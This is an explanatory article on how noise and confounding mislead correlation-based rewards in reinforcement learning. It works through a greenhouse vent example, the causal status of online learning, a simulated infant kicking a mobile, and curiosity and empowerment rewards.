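# How environmental noise and confounding mislead correlation-based rewards in reinforcement learning

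## How rewards act through correlation, and two ways the environment can mislead them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. After the agent acts, it receives a number that rates the result, but it is not shown the right action. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high numbers. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go, to control robots, and to further train language models that have already learned to predict text.

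Most reinforcement learning relies on correlation. When an action and a good outcome occur together, the agent strengthens the action without checking what would have happened otherwise. This works as long as the action caused the outcome. But outcomes also have other causes, such as the weather, other people, or a faulty instrument. Some of these only add noise, so the agent needs more trials to detect the effect of its actions. Others also influence which action is taken. The correlation can then favor the wrong action, and collecting more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

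### A controller and its policy

The problem is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

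A greenhouse has one motorised vent, operated by a controller. Each morning the controller reads the soil moisture (the state) and either opens the vent for the day or leaves it shut (the action). In the evening a camera compares the day's growth with the seasonal norm and reports the difference in points as the reward. The return on a given morning is the total of these points from that day to the end of the season, with later days discounted. The controller's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 0.3 probability of opening the vent when the soil is dry. Learning means adjusting the policy's numerical parameters θ to increase the expected return J.

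To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that every morning looks the same to the controller and that each day is a separate episode, so the return equals the reward. A is 1 if the vent is open and 0 if it is shut, and R is the reward.

### Why the basic update is a covariance

The controller has no formula for plant growth, so it cannot calculate directly how J changes with θ. The score-function method gets round this by differentiating the policy alone. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces the idea to papers of 1968 and 1969, and in 1992 Ronald Williams built the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE on it. Expected reward is the sum over actions of π(a|s) times the mean reward of a. Its gradient is therefore the sum of mean reward times ∇π(a|s), and since ∇π equals π times ∇log π, the whole thing becomes an average that the agent can estimate from its own trials:

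∇J = E[R ∇log π(a|s)]

The quantity ∇log π(a|s) is called the score. It is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. After each trial, the agent takes a step in that direction proportional to the reward.

Nothing here looks like a correlation yet. One more line brings it out. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the score averages to zero:

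E[∇log π(a|s)] = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. The policy gradient is the mean of R times ∇log π(a|s), and ∇log π(a|s) has mean zero, so the gradient equals Cov(R, ∇log π(a|s)). *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) derives this for language models, where the action is a whole response to a prompt, but the algebra is the same for a vent.

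In the greenhouse, let p be the probability of opening the vent and let θ be its log-odds. The score is then 1 − p on days with the vent open and −p on days with it shut. The covariance of reward and score, which gives the gradient, is p(1 − p) times the difference between the mean reward on open days and the mean reward on shut days. At p = 1/2, the gradient is a quarter of that difference. The agent learns only from this comparison of two averages.

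### Seeing an open vent and opening it

"The mean reward on days with the vent open" can refer to two different numbers. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both the sprinkler and the rain make the pavement slippery. If we pick out the days on which the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, we also pick out certain seasons and their rain. This doesn't happen if we set the sprinkler to ten minutes ourselves, because the season then no longer affects how long it runs.

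Pearl writes the second case as do(a), an intervention that sets the action to a from outside. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains how to compute its effects using a graph with an arrow from every cause to each of its direct effects. The probability that all the variables take a given set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The intervention do(a) removes the arrows that lead into the action, fixes the action at a, and leaves every other factor in the product unchanged.

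With this notation it is easy to say what lies outside the agent's control. A variable U is exogenous if P(U | do(a)) = P(U) for every action a, in other words if no action changes how likely its values are. Schulte and Poupart's own illustration is a visit to the doctor. Illness is far more common among people who visit one, but sending a person to the doctor does not make that person ill. Whatever the action can change is endogenous, such as the temperature inside the greenhouse. (The word has a narrower sense in the theory of causal models, where an exogenous variable is one with no causes inside the model. Today's weather depends on yesterday's, so in a model that contains both it is exogenous only in the sense used here.)

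Whether an exogenous variable U is harmful depends on how it relates to the action. U acts as noise if it affects the reward but is independent of the action, given what the agent observes. It is a confounder if it affects the reward, also influenced the choice of action, and is missing from the learner's observations. In the greenhouse, outdoor heat can be either, depending on who operates the vent.

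### Noise: the right answer, slowly

Suppose first that the controller flips a coin every morning to decide whether to open the vent, and that R = A + U. Opening the vent is worth 1 point, and U is the effect of the weather, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected gradient is then E[A × score] + E[U × score]. Because the coin flip is independent of the weather, the second term equals E[U] × E[score], which is zero because the average score is zero. The expected gradient is therefore 1/4 with or without the weather.

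Individual updates, however, scatter around 1/4 with a standard deviation of about 5. If the weather follows a bell curve, a single day's update moves the policy towards opening only about 52% of the time. To measure the effect itself, the controller needs the difference between the two actions' averages, which has a standard error of 10 × √(2/n) after n trials of each action. Reducing that error to 0.5 takes 800 trials per action, or 1,600 days, and the true effect is still only two standard errors from zero. Halving the error again takes four times as many trials. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the general point that the estimator is unbiased over many batches of data, but any one batch can miss the true gradient.

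The standard way to make learning more efficient is to subtract a reference value, called the baseline b, from the reward before crediting the action. The update becomes (R − b) times the score. Because the score averages zero, subtracting b doesn't change the expected gradient. The baseline can also depend on the state, since b(s) is a fixed number within any one state and the same cancellation applies. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) states the result for an arbitrary function of the state.

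Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If someone recalibrated the camera so that every day earned 100 more points, the best action would stay the same, but the updates would have a standard deviation of about 50 and the controller would need about a hundred times as many days. Subtracting 100 from each reward removes this extra scatter. A baseline that uses the state can reduce the noise further. If the controller also reads a morning forecast that accounts for three quarters of the variance in U, a baseline built on the forecast cuts the requirement from 800 trials per action to 200, though weather that could not be foreseen that morning still adds noise.

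All this depends on the action not affecting the baseline. Han and Hu require b to be independent of the action given the state, which in their setting is the prompt. The evening temperature inside the greenhouse violates this condition because the vent changes that temperature, so subtracting it would remove part of the effect the controller is trying to learn. Rewards that arrived before the action are harmless, as a baseline is, because they were already fixed when the agent chose. Their expected contribution is zero, so the agent can leave them out.

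The mean reward is the most common baseline, but not always the best. Han and Hu show that the variance is lowest when b is an average of rewards weighted by the squared length of the score. For a controller that opens the vent on half of all days, the two baselines are equal. For one that opens it on nine days in ten, the mean reward is 0.9 and the best baseline is 0.1, because the rare days when the vent stays shut produce the longest steps. They expect this gap to matter for language models, where longer responses have longer scores and length is correlated with reward.

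The algebra assumes that the policy that acts is also the policy being trained. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied language models for which this is not quite true, because one piece of software generates the responses and another, with slightly different arithmetic, computes the updates. The average score is then no longer zero, and the expected update is the covariance plus a second term, the mean reward times the mean score, which they call drift. Under a constant reward of 1, an exact system would learn nothing on average, as it should, but a mismatched one keeps moving towards the slightly distorted copy of itself that generates the responses. When they perturbed this copy in a small model, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with the group average subtracted from the rewards. So here a baseline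 does change the expected update, and improves it. Their remedy subtracts the mean score instead, and it matched or beat the usual corrections under coarse rounding of the model's numbers. This error comes from the training software and would occur even in an environment without noise.

### Confounding: the wrong answer, precisely

Now suppose that the controller can't choose its actions by flipping coins and must learn from an old log, kept when a gardener worked the vent by hand. Half of all days were hot. Heat reduces growth by 4 points and an open vent adds 1, even on hot days, so R = A − 4U, with U = 1 on hot days and U = 0 on cool ones. The gardener could feel the heat and opened the vent on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. The log records the vent and growth, but not the temperature.

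| | Vent open | Vent shut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward in the log | −2.6 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Mean reward if someone sets the vent | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The first row mixes the effect of opening the vent with the effect of the heat that led the gardener to open it. Nine in ten open days were hot, which gives 1 − 4 × 0.9 = −2.6, while one in ten shut days were hot, which gives −4 × 0.1 = −0.4. In the second row, half the days in each column are hot. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the general rule as two sums over the hidden variable u that differ only in their weights. The observed average weights each value of u by P(u|s,a), its frequency among cases where a occurred, and the interventional average weights it by P(u|s), its frequency overall. The observed average is liable to mislead when these weights differ.

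More data makes the misleading estimate more precise without correcting it. The standard error of the observed difference is about 0.06 with 800 days of each action and about 0.002 with a million, but the difference stays at −2.2, so a learner that trusts it will keep the vent shut. A less consistent gardener can also make the difference negative. If the vent matches the heat on a share m of days, the observed difference is 1 − 4(2m − 1), which is negative when m exceeds 62.5%.

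Subtracting a baseline doesn't help either, because taking the same number from both columns leaves their difference unchanged. Knowing the temperature, which the log omits, would help. On hot days the reward is −3 with the vent open and −4 with it shut, and on cool days it is 1 with the vent open and 0 with it shut, so opening the vent has an effect of +1 on both kinds of day. Without the temperature, the log can at best narrow the true effect to a range.

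The same pattern occurs in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, experienced doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe condition that the records do not show. Severe conditions have worse outcomes whatever the treatment, so aggressive treatment is correlated with poor outcomes in the records even if it helps.

### Why an agent's own trials escape the problem

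When the controller goes back to setting the vent by coin flip, heat no longer affects the vent, though the days are as hot as before and heat still subtracts 4 points. The expected difference between the two averages is now +1, and 32 trials of each action bring the standard error down to 0.5. Changing who chooses the action, and on what grounds, was enough to turn heat from a confounder into ordinary noise.

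If a coin flip chooses the agent's actions, the conditional averages that the agent computes are obviously causal effects. Schulte and Poupart argue that the coin is unnecessary, because these averages are causal effects whenever the agent learns from its own exploration. The steps of their argument are not equally secure, so it helps to examine them separately.

Rewards and next states come after the action, so they cannot have caused it. With reverse causation ruled out, an observed average can differ from an interventional one only if the action and outcome share a common cause that the learner has not taken into account.

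When an agent learns online, that is, by interacting with the environment directly, the behaviour policy that produces the data and the policy the agent is learning use the same observations. Schulte and Poupart call this observation-equivalence. The two policies may still differ, as when an agent usually follows its current policy but sometimes picks a random action. An agent that learns from a stored buffer of its own past trials also meets the condition.

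From this they infer that the learner observes every cause of the actions in its data. The agent's beliefs about hidden parts of the world may also influence its choice, but it formed those beliefs from earlier observations and actions, which the learner also has. Hidden variables can therefore affect the action only through what the agent observed.

The intervention do(a) removes only one factor from the product, the probability of the action given its direct causes. If the learner holds all those causes fixed, this factor is the same in the numerator and the denominator of the conditional probability and cancels out, so P(Y | x, a) = P(Y | x, do(a)) for any later outcome Y. The equality therefore holds for the next reward and the next state, and also for the action's long-run value, which builds up step by step from these two.

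The mathematics is sound, and other work supports the conclusion. Kaddour and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is already causal, and their short answer is yes. Gonzalez-Soto and Orihuela Espina (2019) disagree in *Reinforcement Learning is not a Causal problem*, arguing that the field as currently formulated works at the level of association. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues likewise describe rewards and transitions as statistical rather than causal estimates. Much of this disagreement seems to be about terminology. A standard algorithm contains no causal model and computes ordinary averages, but under Schulte and Poupart's condition those averages equal the effects of actions.

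### Where the condition fails

In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the published version of the argument, Schulte and Poupart (2025) state the condition as a test of whether the learner itself could have carried out the policy that generated the data. It could if its observations include everything that the policy used. The gardener's log fails this test because the controller has no thermometer and so cannot open the vent "when it is hot". Much offline learning also fails, because the data come from someone else and part of the state is hidden. Imitation fails when the demonstrator sees more than the imitator. Schulte and Poupart borrow a driving example from earlier work, in which a driver brakes on seeing the tail lights of the car in front, and a program learns from drone footage that shows every car's position and speed but no tail lights.

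The main example in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning* comes from ice hockey. A player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the shot goes in only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Each of the two is healthy half the time. An observer who cannot judge health sees half of all close shots go in. If a player is ordered to shoot from close range regardless of health, the rate falls to a quarter. In lecture slides on the paper, Schulte and Poupart describe a coach who copies a rival team's habit of shooting from close range, gets half the rival's success rate and blames the players. For a player who learns from experience and knows their own health, the observed rate and the rate under intervention are both one half. The player cannot see the goalkeeper's health either, but it does not influence the decision to shoot, so it only adds noise.

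Offline data can still pass the test. AlphaGo first trained on games between Go masters, and Schulte and Poupart count this as a safe case because the full state of the game is visible on the board. They are right about a move's effect on the next position, but safety is less clear for a learner that credits each move with the final result of the game. Strong players choose different moves and also play the rest of the game better, so their strength, which is not visible on the board, is a common cause of the move and the win.

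The weakest step is probably the one from learning online to knowing the causes of one's own actions. Schulte and Poupart support this step by saying that an agent is transparent to itself. This is close to true by construction for software that stores every input to its policy. It stops being true if the learner discards an input that the policy used, and it is doubtful for people. A gardener who opens the vent on a hunch, without noticing that the hunch comes from the heat, could wrongly conclude from years of first-hand experience that open vents are bad for plants. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) propose in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with this sort of bias treat the action it was about to take as another observation and use it when choosing what to do.

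A related failure can occur when a model that learned by imitation starts to act. A sequence model trained on the gardener's log, with the temperature included, would learn that open vents go with hot days. If it later opens the vent itself and treats that action as evidence, it will infer that the day is hot. *Shaking the foundations*, a technical report on sequence models, describes such errors as delusions and shows that they disappear if the model treats its own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about the weather. According to Briglia's *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, policies become especially brittle in settings with several agents when full observability and online learning are unavailable.

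Even where every step holds, the result covers only the effects of actions and does not justify interpreting the observations themselves causally. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, a car that learned to drive in sunny California may associate a blue sky with safety. Its estimates of what braking does under a blue sky can be sound, and it may still drive badly where the sky is blue and the road is icy. The result also concerns averages over everything the agent cannot see, so the agent cannot use it to determine, after a particular failure, whether another action would have succeeded then.

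## A simulated infant learning that its kicks move a mobile

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tied a ribbon between a baby's leg and a mobile over the crib to study how babies discover what they can control. Kicking then moves the mobile, and many babies kick more within minutes. In *From Kicking to Causality*, Xu and Triesch (2025) rebuilt this experiment in a physics simulator and added a random force that shakes the mobile regardless of what the infant does.

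They report that rewards based on how much the mobile moves stopped working under the shaking, while a reward they derived from causal inference kept working. They conclude that an agent must go beyond correlation to find out what it controls. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the shaking is independent of the kicks, which makes it noise and not a confounder. The reward that kept working is also a measure of correlation, but it is less affected by this kind of noise.

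### The body, the crib and the rope

The simulated infant, MIMo, has the body of an 18-month-old and lies on its back with its head and torso fixed. It receives 47 numbers for its joint angles and a 128-by-128-pixel colour image from one eye. A neural network, which Xu and Triesch trained beforehand and froze, compresses each image into 64 numbers, written h.

MIMo can move 12 joints, three in each limb. At every step, it chooses either no torque or full torque for each joint separately, and a coin flip sets the direction of the torque. The torque lasts 200 milliseconds, and the movement then plays out for another 400 milliseconds before the next choice.

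A run has 2,500 steps, about 25 minutes of simulated time. For the first 500 steps, nothing connects MIMo to the mobile. For the next 1,500, a rope that MIMo cannot see ties one of its wrists or ankles to the mobile. For the last 500, the rope is gone. In the noisy version, a force of 40 newtons, roughly the weight of a four-kilogram object, pushes the mobile in a new random direction 200 times a second throughout the run.

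MIMo learns with Expected SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action from the agent's experience. The discount factor is only 0.1, so these estimates depend almost entirely on the next reward. MIMo chooses actions partly at random, favoring those with higher estimated values. Xu and Triesch also subtract 0.2 from the value of moving, as a mild penalty for using energy. With their settings, a joint moves about 34% of the time when moving and resting have equal value before the penalty.

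### Four intrinsic rewards

Nothing in the crib pays MIMo for kicking, so it has to compute its own reward. Xu and Triesch compared four.

- Mobile trajectory length is the distance the mobile travels during a step. A real infant could not measure this exactly, so it serves as an idealised reference.
- Representation trajectory length is the distance that h travels, which approximates how much the view changes.
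- Surprise is the distance between the h that MIMo expected after its action and the h that followed.
- The Causal Action Influence Score, or CAIS, compares two probability distributions. One is p(h|a), the distribution of what MIMo sees after action a. The other is p(h), the distribution of what it sees after any action, in the proportions in which it currently acts.

If the action makes no difference, the two distributions in CAIS should be the same and the score zero. To measure how far apart they are, Xu and Triesch use the 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the least work that turns one heap into the other, counting the amount of sand times the distance it travels. For outcomes that are single numbers, there is a simple formula:

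W₁(p₁, p₂) = ∫₀¹ |q₁(τ) − q₂(τ)| dτ

Here q(τ) is the quantile function, the value below which a share τ of the outcomes fall. If an action shifts every outcome by 1, each quantile also shifts by 1 and the distance is 1, however widely the outcomes scatter. For the same shift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the difference between distributions, shrinks as the scatter grows. It also becomes infinite when an outcome possible under the first distribution is impossible under the second.

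MIMo has to learn these distributions as it goes. For each one, it keeps 49 estimated quantiles, from the 2% level to the 98% level in steps of 2%, and adjusts them after each observation. At the 90% level, an outcome above the estimate raises it with a weight of 0.9, and an outcome below lowers it with a weight of 0.1. These adjustments balance when one outcome in ten lies above the estimate, which is what the 90% quantile means. The match is approximate because the loss function reduces the effect of small errors. The score is roughly the average gap between the two sets of 49 quantiles. The formula needs outcomes that are single numbers, but h has 64, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles this.

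### What the simulations found

Mobile movement, visual change and CAIS all worked as rewards when the mobile was undisturbed. Each rose when the rope connected the limb to the mobile, and the agents learned a higher value for moving that limb.

Under the random force, mobile movement and visual change were high and erratic in all three phases, and the agents trained on them did not learn which limb was connected to the mobile. CAIS still rose for the connected limb while the rope was attached, and stayed low for the others. In this condition, only the agents trained with CAIS learned the right policy.

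Xu and Triesch plot these results as curves with bands of one standard deviation, without a table. The curves show which rewards worked, but not exactly by how much or how strong the force must be before movement fails.

They also added surprise to the other rewards. When experimenters disconnect the mobile, some babies briefly kick more, which psychologists call an extinction burst. Adding surprise to CAIS produced such a burst with and without the shaking, but adding it to either movement reward did not. Without shaking, the drop in the movement reward at disconnection outweighed the rise in surprise. With shaking, noise obscured the rise.

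### Why the amount of movement is a poor signal

A one-dimensional calculation illustrates how shaking can hide a kick, though it does not model the simulator. Suppose the mobile moves along a line, and shaking displaces it over one step by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A kick adds a push of size a.

Without shaking, a kick of size 1 raises the distance moved from 0 to 1. With shaking, the push adds to the distance when it happens to point the same way as the random displacement, and reduces it when the two are opposed. These cases almost cancel. If the shaking follows a bell curve and is much stronger than the push, the average distance rises by only about

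a² / (σ√(2π))

With a = 1 and σ = 5 that is 0.08 instead of 1.

The distance varies from step to step with a standard deviation of about 3. The agent would need more than 11,000 trials of each action for the effect to be two standard errors from zero, the threshold used for the greenhouse, but MIMo has the rope for only 1,500 steps. An agent that recorded the direction of the displacement as well as its size would need 200 trials of each action.

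The movement reward still favors the right action here, since its average is slightly higher after a kick, and a learner that trained long enough could detect the difference. Xu and Triesch write that the agent reinforces spurious correlations, but these arise by chance and average out over more samples, so the agent fails because it has too little data.

In the same illustration, the Wasserstein distance between outcomes with and without a kick stays at 1 because the kick shifts the whole distribution. This advantage depends on the kick always pushing the same way. If a kick pushes left or right at random, the distribution keeps its centre and becomes only slightly wider, and the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.08, which equals the increase in average distance. MIMo's torques have random directions, but a rope can only pull, so the kicks probably moved the mobile in a fairly consistent direction.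 That would explain why the score worked.

Another part of the advantage comes from averaging. Mobile movement is a raw measurement from a single step and includes all of that step's noise. CAIS is a distance between two estimates that MIMo has built up over many steps, so it changes little from one step to the next. A fairer test would have MIMo learn the average movement that follows each action and use that as the reward. Xu and Triesch did not include this comparison, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing distributions from the benefit of averaging.

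### Shaking is noise, and a confounder would still mislead the score

The random force does not influence whether MIMo kicks, so it is not a confounding variable in the usual sense, although Xu and Triesch call it one.

A real confounder would give kicking a high score even when it doesn't move the mobile. Suppose a parent rocks the crib in half of all steps, which displaces the mobile by 10 units and also startles the baby. The baby kicks in 90% of the steps with rocking and 10% of those without, and there is no rope. The mobile is then displaced after 90% of kicks but in only 50% of steps overall, so the Wasserstein distance between p(h|kick) and p(h) is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

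An agent that learns from its own actions has some protection against confounding, as Schulte and Poupart showed, but only if it compares actions taken under the same observations. CAIS as defined compares everything that follows a kick with everything that follows any action. If MIMo kicked more when the mobile hung in a certain place, and the mobile tended to stay there, the score could rise even with no rope attached. This effect was evidently small in the experiment, since the limbs without a rope kept low scores. It could matter more for a trained agent in a richer environment, whose actions depend heavily on what it sees.

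The score is causal because of how MIMo chooses its actions. By itself, the distance between p(h|a) and p(h) measures only association, since it is zero when action and outcome are statistically independent and positive otherwise.

### Rare actions score higher

The comparison with p(h) has another consequence, which the paper does not discuss. MIMo's own kicks are part of p(h). Let p be the probability of a kick, and D the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes of kicking and of resting. Since p(h) is a mixture of the two with weights p and 1 − p, the scores are

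kick: (1 − p)D
rest: pD

An indifferent MIMo moves a joint 34% of the time, so a kick scores 0.66D and resting scores 0.34D. If MIMo learned to kick 80% of the time, a kick would score 0.2D and resting 0.8D, even though the rope and its effect would be the same. An agent that follows this score therefore tends towards kicking half the time, or slightly less because of the 0.2 penalty on moving. If the estimate of p(h) lags behind the agent's behaviour, the kick keeps its high score for longer, but the agent still tends towards the same rate.

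The paper models resting only through the penalty, which Xu and Triesch describe as a natural inclination towards rest. The penalty also happens to keep kicks in the minority initially, when the score favours them.

In their follow-up, *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) instead average the scores for moving and resting. With the 1-Wasserstein distance, this average would be D/2 whatever the kicking rate. They use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the mean squared gap between quantiles. For two well-separated outcomes, the average then depends only weakly on the rate, at about 0.67D when the limb moves 20% of the time and 0.71D when it moves half the time.

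An average of this kind measures how much a limb matters, but not whether to move it or keep it still. A rule in the model determines that by making limbs with above-average scores move more often. The increase in kicking that the model is meant to explain therefore comes partly from this rule.

The follow-up also explicitly assumes there are no confounders, and it leaves out the physics. It models the mobile's movement as a single random number, centred on 5 when the connected limb moves and on 0 otherwise. The numbers have very little scatter, so the follow-up does not test the noisy condition again.

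### When noise itself is the reward

Surprise, the third reward in the crib, belongs to a family of methods that reward an agent for going where it predicts badly, on the theory that bad predictions mark places where there is something to learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments using only this reward, measured as the squared error in predicting features of the next observation. With one way of choosing the features, the agents scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although they were not trained on the game score.

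Rewarding prediction error has a well-known weakness, the noisy-TV problem. An agent can't predict static on a screen, so its prediction error stays high however long it watches. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though agents sometimes still learned the task.

Shaking hides the effect of a kick on the mobile's movement, but more trials reveal it. More trials do not stop a television from attracting the agent, because the expected reward for watching it really is high. In the one-dimensional illustration, a perfect model would still make an average error of about 4 units per step on the shaken mobile, and no error on a predictable toy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that a bonus of this kind may never fade, and that a lasting bonus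 can prevent the trained policy from being optimal.

MIMo's head and camera are fixed, so it cannot run into this problem in the usual way, by choosing to watch the shaking. It sees the shaking whether it kicks or rests, so the shaking adds about the same surprise in both cases. If MIMo could turn its head, a surprise reward would encourage it to keep looking at the shaken mobile.

One remedy is to predict only what matters to the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of moving leaves, which are hard to predict but don't matter to the agent. Their method learns features of the scene by using two successive observations to guess which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with this guess, so the features tend to leave them out. But the features still capture a television that the agent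 controls with a remote, because its actions change the picture. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, describe how this result led researchers to look for other rewards.

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another remedy, which is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. Predictions of static don't improve, so static produces no reward. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues still knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this improvement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures it with two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error.

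They tested it in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. When one wall showed random pixels, their agent visited 1,434 places, and when one of the actions brought up random pictures it visited 1,340, the best result in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards novelty was marginally ahead. In a continuous control task they measured the share of the possible states that each method reached:

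| Reward | Without noise | With noise the agent can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row shows the remote-control problem clearly. Learning progress ranked first under noise, but that ranking is less certain because it comes from five runs whose results varied by more than the method's lead. Its robustness also had a drawback in this task, since four of its six rivals explored more when there was no noise.

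*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) keeps the prediction error but subtracts an estimate of the part that training cannot remove. The method starts from the improvement in the model's predictions over everything the agent has seen so far, a reward that would take too much computation to use directly. When rewards at all times count equally, the total simplifies to a sum over steps of the current error minus the error that the finished model would make on the same step. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate this final error while the model is still training. It can do so early because learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. In a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions, the model learned faster and became more accurate with this reward than with rewards based on raw error or visit counts.

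Subtracting the critic's estimate resembles subtracting a baseline in a policy gradient, except that the estimate deliberately depends on the action. The agent should come to prefer opening a new door to watching static, even when both currently have the same error.

### Rewards for having influence

CAIS is closer to another family of rewards, which the agent receives for being able to affect things. The best known is empowerment. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe it as maximising the mutual information between actions and their outcomes, regardless of how valuable those outcomes are. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is high when the agent has many actions available and each leads to a recognisably different result.

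Static that the agent can't affect adds no empowerment. A remote control that brings up random pictures adds a little, because what appears on the screen depends on whether the agent pressed the button. But the choice of whether to press it can carry at most one bit of information, however unpredictable the pictures are, while prediction error has no such limit.

Yiu and colleagues argue that seeking empowerment and learning causes support each other, because an accurate causal model gives an agent more control, and seeking control reveals causal relations. This argument holds only if the agent's actions count as interventions. Intentional actions often do, as they note, but the startled baby's kicks in the rocked crib don't.

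Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for robots that depends on the situation. A robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state s′, given the current state s:

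C(s) = average over actions a of KL( p(s′|s,a) ‖ p(s′|s) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Like CAIS, the formula compares what follows one action with what follows actions in general, but it avoids two of the problems above. It holds the current state fixed, so causes the robot can observe don't distort the result. It also averages over actions drawn uniformly at random instead of in the proportions the robot currently uses, so an action's measured influence doesn't depend on how often the robot takes it. The computation uses a neural network to predict the object's next position for 64 randomly drawn actions.

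The measure rates states, not individual actions. When an arm is next to an object, the object's position depends on the arm's choice of action even if the arm moves away, because another action would have pushed the object. A robot can therefore use the measure to identify where it has control, but not whether it has just used that control.

In a simulated pick-and-place task, Seitzer and colleagues tested how well the measure detects when the arm can affect the object. Its average precision was 0.96, against 0.73 for a rival measure based only on how uncertain the object's next position is. Accuracy declined gradually when they added noise to the observations. With influence as the only reward, the robot learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Adding influence as a bonus to the task reward got the robot to a 60% success rate four times as fast.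 Another of their tasks puts the object on a table that rotates by itself, which resembles the shaken mobile but is simpler. There too, the robot learned faster when it replayed the attempts with the most influence more often.

They acknowledge that this depends on the robot observing the full state, which rules out confounding between its action and the effect, and on its being told which part of the state is the object. MIMo has neither advantage, since it has to work from an image and the rope is invisible.

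In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch argue that measures based on uncertainty miss some causes. They simulated a kick that throws the mobile to one side or the other at random, which makes the outcome less predictable than resting does. Their model detected the connection, but a rival model that equates control with lower uncertainty did not. This is a fair criticism of the rival, but it doesn't apply to empowerment, which is based on mutual information. Mutual information weights each action by how often it occurs, whereas the rival weights moving and resting equally even if the limb rarely moves. With that weighting by frequency, mutual information is positive whenever the action changes the distribution of outcomes.

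### Do real infants need a causal model?

Xu and Triesch present CAIS as a psychologically plausible account of how babies discover what they control. Researchers have long disputed whether babies need anything so elaborate. The classic explanation is conditioning, in which the mobile's movement acts as a reward and the baby repeats whatever produces it. *Making the World Behave*, a 2021 review of the mobile experiments, reports that computer simulations can reproduce the increase in kicking with reinforcement learning alone, without any representation of cause and effect. In the best known simulation, a simple "babybot" just repeats movements that were followed by an effect.

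The evidence from babies is also less consistent than textbook accounts suggest. Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2025), in *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm*, count two findings as reliable. First, at five to six months, babies move the limb connected to the mobile more than their other limbs, often within the first minute. Second, babies whose movements control the mobile are more active than babies who watch a mobile that moves equally often but at random. The extinction burst, which Xu and Triesch use as evidence for their model, appears in only some studies.

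The comparison with a randomly moving mobile matters most here, because it separates an interest in control from an interest in movement. *Meaning from movement and stillness* (Sloan, Jones and Kelso, 2023) reports a version of this comparison within the same babies, using motion-capture cameras to track 16 infants aged three to four months. When an experimenter moved the mobile, the babies' foot movement fell by 34% compared with a still mobile. In their most active minute with the mobile connected to one foot, they moved that foot about 10 metres a minute, compared with 6 when the experimenter moved the mobile. So the sight of a moving mobile does not by itself make babies kick. This counts against the idea that movement simply excites them, but less clearly against conditioning, which only requires that babies find the movement rewarding enough to repeat an action that produces it.

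Sloan and colleagues also found that babies explored in short bursts, moving and pausing for two to three seconds at a time. They argue that the pauses are informative, because a baby that never stopped kicking could not rule out that something else was moving the mobile. This fits the formula for CAIS, whose score (1 − p)D approaches zero as the probability p of a kick approaches 1, because few moments without a kick remain for comparison.

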